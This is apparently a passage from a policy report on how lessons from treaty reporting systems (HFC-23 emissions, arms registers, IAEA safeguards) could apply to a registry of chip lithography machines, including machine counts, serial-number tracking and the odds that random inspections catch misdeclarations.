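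The most serious inaccuracy is in reports of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of making another refrigerant. Members' reports leave out 75–89% of the emissions that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements, according to IISD. China accounts for about 20–50% of the unreported emissions.

Some factories may be hiding emissions, while others may honestly overestimate how much of the gas they destroy. The gap does not show that penalties caused either. Data can be badly incomplete even when the reporting rate is 98%, and scientists found the problem here because they could measure the gas without relying on the reports.

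### Why arms reporting has no such measure

The UN Register is voluntary and has no membership, so there is nothing to take away from a state that doesn't report. Arms Trade Treaty members are legally required to report, but they have not agreed on a penalty for those that don't.

Withholding money from states until they report would work badly. The treaty's Voluntary Trust Fund helps states that lack the staff to report, so they would lose the help they need. A wealthy late reporter such as France would have no added incentive to report on time.

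A CITES-style trade suspension would be more forceful, but exporters would lose sales and buyers might lack weapons they needed for their defence. Governments are unlikely to accept that just because a partner failed to file a report, and they would be even less likely to stop buying French aircraft for that reason.

States could also leave a treaty to avoid its penalties. The ozone treaty discourages this because its members restrict trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Arms Trade Treaty members may trade arms with non-members, several of which are among the world's largest arms exporters. A state facing a penalty for missing reports could therefore withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty on 90 days' notice and keep most of its suppliers. It would still owe any reports already overdue, but none for later years.

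## Which of these lessons carry over to lithography machines?

Most lessons from the older systems carry over to lithography machines, which are easier to register than arms, chemicals or nuclear material because so few companies sell them. A state can leave the Arms Trade Treaty and still buy weapons from most of its suppliers, but it can only buy an EUV machine from ASML. Some lessons should work better for lithography machines, because the secretariat could check each declaration against a short list of sales. The lessons help least with machines that a country builds and keeps at home, which is mainly a concern with China.

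### How many machines there are

The table combines figures from *Financial performance* in ASML's 2025 annual report, Nikon (2026), and Canon's *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). "Dry" machines use the same 193-nanometre light as immersion machines, but no film of water. KrF and i-line machines use longer wavelengths and print coarser patterns.

| Maker | Period | EUV | Other types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
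| ASML | 2025 | 48 | 279 (immersion, dry, KrF and i-line) | 327 |
| Nikon | Year to March 2026 | 0 | 27 (3 dry, 4 KrF, 20 i-line) | 27 |
| Canon | 2026, projected | 0 | 238 (69 KrF, 169 i-line) | 238 |

*Japan's Canon says interest in new chipmaking tools exceed expectations* (Nussey and Uranaka, 2024) reports that Canon sold 187 machines in 2023. Chinese makers do not appear to publish comparable figures.

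Nikon estimates that the world market was 570 machines in 2025. ASML and Nikon sold about 354 of those, and Canon could have sold most of the other 216 or so. If it did, Nikon's total includes few Chinese machines, either because Chinese firms sold few or because Nikon could not count them.

Nikon sold no immersion machines in its latest financial year and expects to sell three in the next. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) describes Nikon as a once fierce competitor whose share shrank during the 2010s. Canon's figures include only KrF and i-line machines. Almost all new EUV and immersion machines, the two types that matter most for AI chips, therefore now come from the Dutch company ASML, apart from any made in China.

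Manufacturers' sales totals can overstate how many machines a registry would cover. ASML reports selling 535 "systems" in 2025, but 208 of those measure or inspect wafers rather than print them. The other 327 comprise 300 new machines and 27 used ones (ASML, 2026). Nikon and Canon also sell lithography machines for flat-panel displays, which a chip registry would leave out.

There seems to be no public count of all the lithography machines in use. ASML's *Strategic report* refers to "thousands" of the company's systems in fabs and estimates that about 95% of those sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Assuming ASML sold an average of 200 to 250 lithography machines a year, between 5,700 and 7,100 would still be running. Many of these are too old to make advanced chips, so a registry of only EUV and immersion machines would be much shorter.

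### What makes a machine easy to track

Unlike a tonne of solvent, each lithography machine can be identified by its serial number, and the maker's engineers normally install it. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff, who maintain, repair and upgrade machines around the clock. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales, so ASML has a commercial reason to know where its machines are and their condition.

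Support engineers also use machine diagnostics to plan maintenance. If a customer let the maker read these remotely, the readings could provide regular evidence that a machine was still running. But chipmakers guard their production data closely and can disconnect a machine, so a lost signal would not prove that anyone had moved it.

The serial number does not show how much a machine can produce. ASML's NXE:3800E, an EUV machine, prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the model before it. In 2025 ASML upgraded some NXE:3800Es already in customers' fabs to reach that speed. It also sells packages that turn older machines into improved models. A state could therefore make more chips without declaring anything new, unless the rules required it to report upgrades.

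Parts can also move from one machine to another. ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories. The rules would have to specify which part identifies the machine, perhaps the main frame. Otherwise, an owner could dispute whether a rebuilt machine was the one in the registry.

### Nil returns and silence

The requirement to file nil returns would carry over well. Most states have no EUV or immersion machines, so their officials could complete the form quickly, and the secretariat could check it against the makers' sales. If the registry also covered every old machine, nil returns would be less reliable, because a ministry may not know about a 1990s machine in a university laboratory.

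Following up with states that fail to report should work better for lithography machines than it does for arms. If one such state has never received an immersion machine and another has received 60, the secretariat knows to contact the second one first. That state would also have a less convincing claim that it lacks the staff to report, since a country that can run advanced fabs can usually find someone to list the machines in them. Training and reminders would therefore matter less than they do under the Arms Trade Treaty, and the harder problem would be a capable government that refuses to report.

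Other members could impose a stronger penalty than arms treaties allow, because they could tell makers to withhold spare parts and service. But this would also end the engineers' visits, which provide some of the best independent evidence of where the machines are. A long suspension of service could leave the secretariat knowing less about the state it most needed to watch.

### Reports from seller and buyer

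Two-sided matching should also work better. The secretariat could pair entries by serial number, much as the IAEA pairs batches of nuclear material by name, instead of guessing which yearly totals belong together.

The seller and the buyer could still report different years for the same machine, as they do for arms. ASML's sales figures count a machine when the company recognises the revenue, and Nikon, whose financial year ends in March, has mentioned delays in installing some machines. However, the serial number would show that both entries describe the same machine.

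Export licences provide a third record. Since November 2025 every EU country has required a licence to export an immersion machine outside the EU, and ASML already needed one from the Dutch government. As with arms, officials would have to match each licence with a delivery.

### Commercial secrets

Some restriction on access to the registry seems unavoidable. A list of every lithography model in a fab would help competitors estimate how many chips it can make and how advanced they are. Publishing only national totals would not always hide this, because in a country with only one advanced chipmaker, the national total is also the company's total.

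Confidentiality would probably do less harm in a lithography registry than in the Arms Trade Treaty, which has no inspectors. If a lithography treaty had inspectors, they could check the confidential entries, as OPCW inspectors do for chemical plants.

The security argument for secrecy is weaker for lithography machines than for Iran's centrifuges. An advanced fab is a huge building whose location is usually public, so listing it in a registry would give an attacker little new information. The exact number and type of machines inside would be more sensitive.

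### The first inventory

Checking the first inventory may be the most valuable lesson to carry over, because every later count builds on that inventory. In North Korea and South Africa, inspectors had to work out from samples and operating records how much nuclear material each state should have had. For imported lithography machines, the makers' sales records would give inspectors much of the equivalent information at the start.

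A state that has received 400 immersion machines, with no record of any leaving, should have about 380 if 95% are still in use. If it declares 360, it needs to explain where the other 20 went.

The 95% figure covers everything ASML has sold in 30 years, so the rate for newer types should be higher. The secretariat could ask about each of the 40 missing machines by serial number, and the state could show that it had sold some and dismantled others for parts. A fab can count its machines, so it cannot blame a gap on measurement error, as a plant that processes plutonium powder can.

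### What random inspections can find

Inspectors could draw a random sample of registered machines and compare the serial number, model and address of each with its entry. Suppose states have misdeclared 20 of 2,000 registered machines. The chance that 100 inspections miss all 20 is:

(1900/2000) × (1899/1999) × … × (1881/1981) ≈ 0.36

Each of the 20 factors is the chance that one more misdeclared machine falls outside the sample. Inspectors would therefore have about a 64% chance of finding at least one misdeclared machine, and they would need about 280 inspections to raise that chance to 95%. The table also gives the results for five misdeclared machines.

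| Random inspections | Chance of finding at least one of 20 | Chance of finding at least one of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 12% |
| 100 | 64% | 23% |
| 200 | 88% | 41% |
| 280 | 95% | 53% |

Even five misdeclared EUV machines would matter to a treaty on AI chips. A 95% chance of finding at least one of them would take about 900 inspections, nearly half the registry. If 100 inspections found nothing wrong, inspectors could be 95% confident only that no more than 57 machines, nearly 3% of the total, were misdeclared.

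The calculation assumes that inspectors choose each machine independently, which would be expensive. If the 2,000 machines were spread evenly over 100 fabs, a random sample of 100 machines would take inspectors to about 64 fabs. Checking all 20 machines at each of five fabs would cover the same number of machines and be much cheaper. But if all 20 misdeclared machines were in one fab, inspectors would have only a 5% chance of visiting it.

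It also assumes that inspectors recognise every misdeclared machine they see. If they recognised only half, because of false serial plates or unreported upgrades, the 64% would fall to about 40%.

These figures come from a sample that can include only registered machines, so every number in the table would stay the same even if another 200 existed that no state had registered. The OPCW has the same problem with chemical plants that nobody has declared.

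### Where the comparison fails

Second-hand sales are the first weak point. ASML sold 38 used machines in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but those figures exclude machines that customers sold to one another. ASML says many customers sell machines they no longer need, some of which go to new owners in new markets. If a broker buys a machine from a closing fab and resells it abroad, the maker's list might still give the old address until the new owner asks for service.

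Records are probably worst for the oldest machines. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, the company is recovering old documentation and reverse-engineering parts, partly because experienced engineers are retiring. Ownership records from those years may be no better than the technical documents. A registry could leave out machines this old without much risk, since they cannot make AI chips. But the earliest immersion machines are now about twenty years old, and their records will eventually have the same problem.

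Machines that a country builds and keeps for itself are a more serious gap. As with the Indian-built tanks missing from the UN Register, there would be no foreign seller's report to check. The maker and the fab could each keep records, but both would answer to the same government.

TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) describes China as still far from obtaining ASML's most advanced technology but steadily strengthening its position in other chipmaking tools. The reported drop in Japanese sales covers many kinds of equipment, so it doesn't show how many lithography machines China makes. Foreign suppliers' sales of lenses and lasers might help check that number, but they would become less useful as Chinese firms learn to make these parts.

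Export controls can also stop makers from servicing machines they have already sold. Since October 2022, American rules have barred US citizens from supporting certain advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. If a maker withdrew completely, its records would end with the last visit. Local engineers could then move the machine, or keep it running with parts from another one.

This resembles the IAEA's loss of continuity in Iran, but it would be easier to repair for imported lithography machines, because inspectors would have a fixed list of serial numbers and could look for each one after a gap. They could not do this for machines made in China.

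Finally, a few states hold most of the machines, so the share of states that report would be an even worse measure of coverage than it is for arms. Tom's Hardware reports that 33% of the tools ASML sold in 2025 went to China, down from 41% in 2024. (If these are shares of revenue, China's share of the machines would be higher, since it cannot buy the most expensive ones.) A registry could receive reports from 190 countries and still be nearly useless if China or the United States did not report.

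Omitting Taiwan would leave a much larger gap in a lithography registry than it does in the UN Register, because TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, has most of its fabs there. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under separate arrangements, so a lithography registry might also be able to cover Taiwan, but China would have to accept a similar arrangement for chip factories.

### Could makers' records replace state reports?

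The case for using makers' records is strong. ASML, Nikon and Canon could give the secretariat the serial number, model, delivery date, first address and latest service visit for each machine they have sold. Three companies could probably do this sooner and in a more consistent format than dozens of ministries. Much of the counting already happens for commercial reasons. TechInsights, for example, counts shipments by type using company reports, information from suppliers and its own analysis (*Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026*, 2026).

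Makers' lists would also make the registry less dependent on small or disorganised national authorities. If a government forgot to file its nil return, the secretariat would still know from the lists that no maker had delivered a machine there.

One objection is that the makers have a reason not to report their own customers. If China buys around a third of ASML's tools, reporting a discrepancy at a Chinese fab could cost the company a lot of business. Contracts may also prevent makers from sharing what their engineers see, so national laws would have to require them to share it. Even then, an engineer who came to repair a laser might not check whether a machine was missing from the next hall.

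China has its own reason to object, because it would have to trust lists from companies in the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments restrict what they may sell to it. The other members would have to trust Chinese makers, whose sales are much less public. A treaty that accepted company records from one side but demanded inspections of the other would be hard to negotiate.

Companies also change in ways that states usually do not. If a maker closed or sold a product line, someone would have to preserve its records and keep them up to date. Nikon made an operating loss of ¥112.4 billion in its latest financial year, mostly because of write-downs in its digital manufacturing business, which makes 3D printers. It also recorded costs in each of its past two financial years for reorganising service bases in the division that makes lithography machines. It plans to sell more of these machines,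 so there is no sign that it is about to leave the business.

Makers' records could replace most of the work of identifying imported machines and establishing when each one arrived, but a state would still have to declare where its machines are now, who owns them and which ones it built itself. The state also has to remain responsible for errors, because the maker isn't a party to the treaty.

The two records are a useful check only if they are independent. A ministry that received ASML's list first could copy it, as Iran may have done with its suppliers' returns to the UN Register. The secretariat would learn more if it collected the state's declaration before showing the ministry the maker's list.
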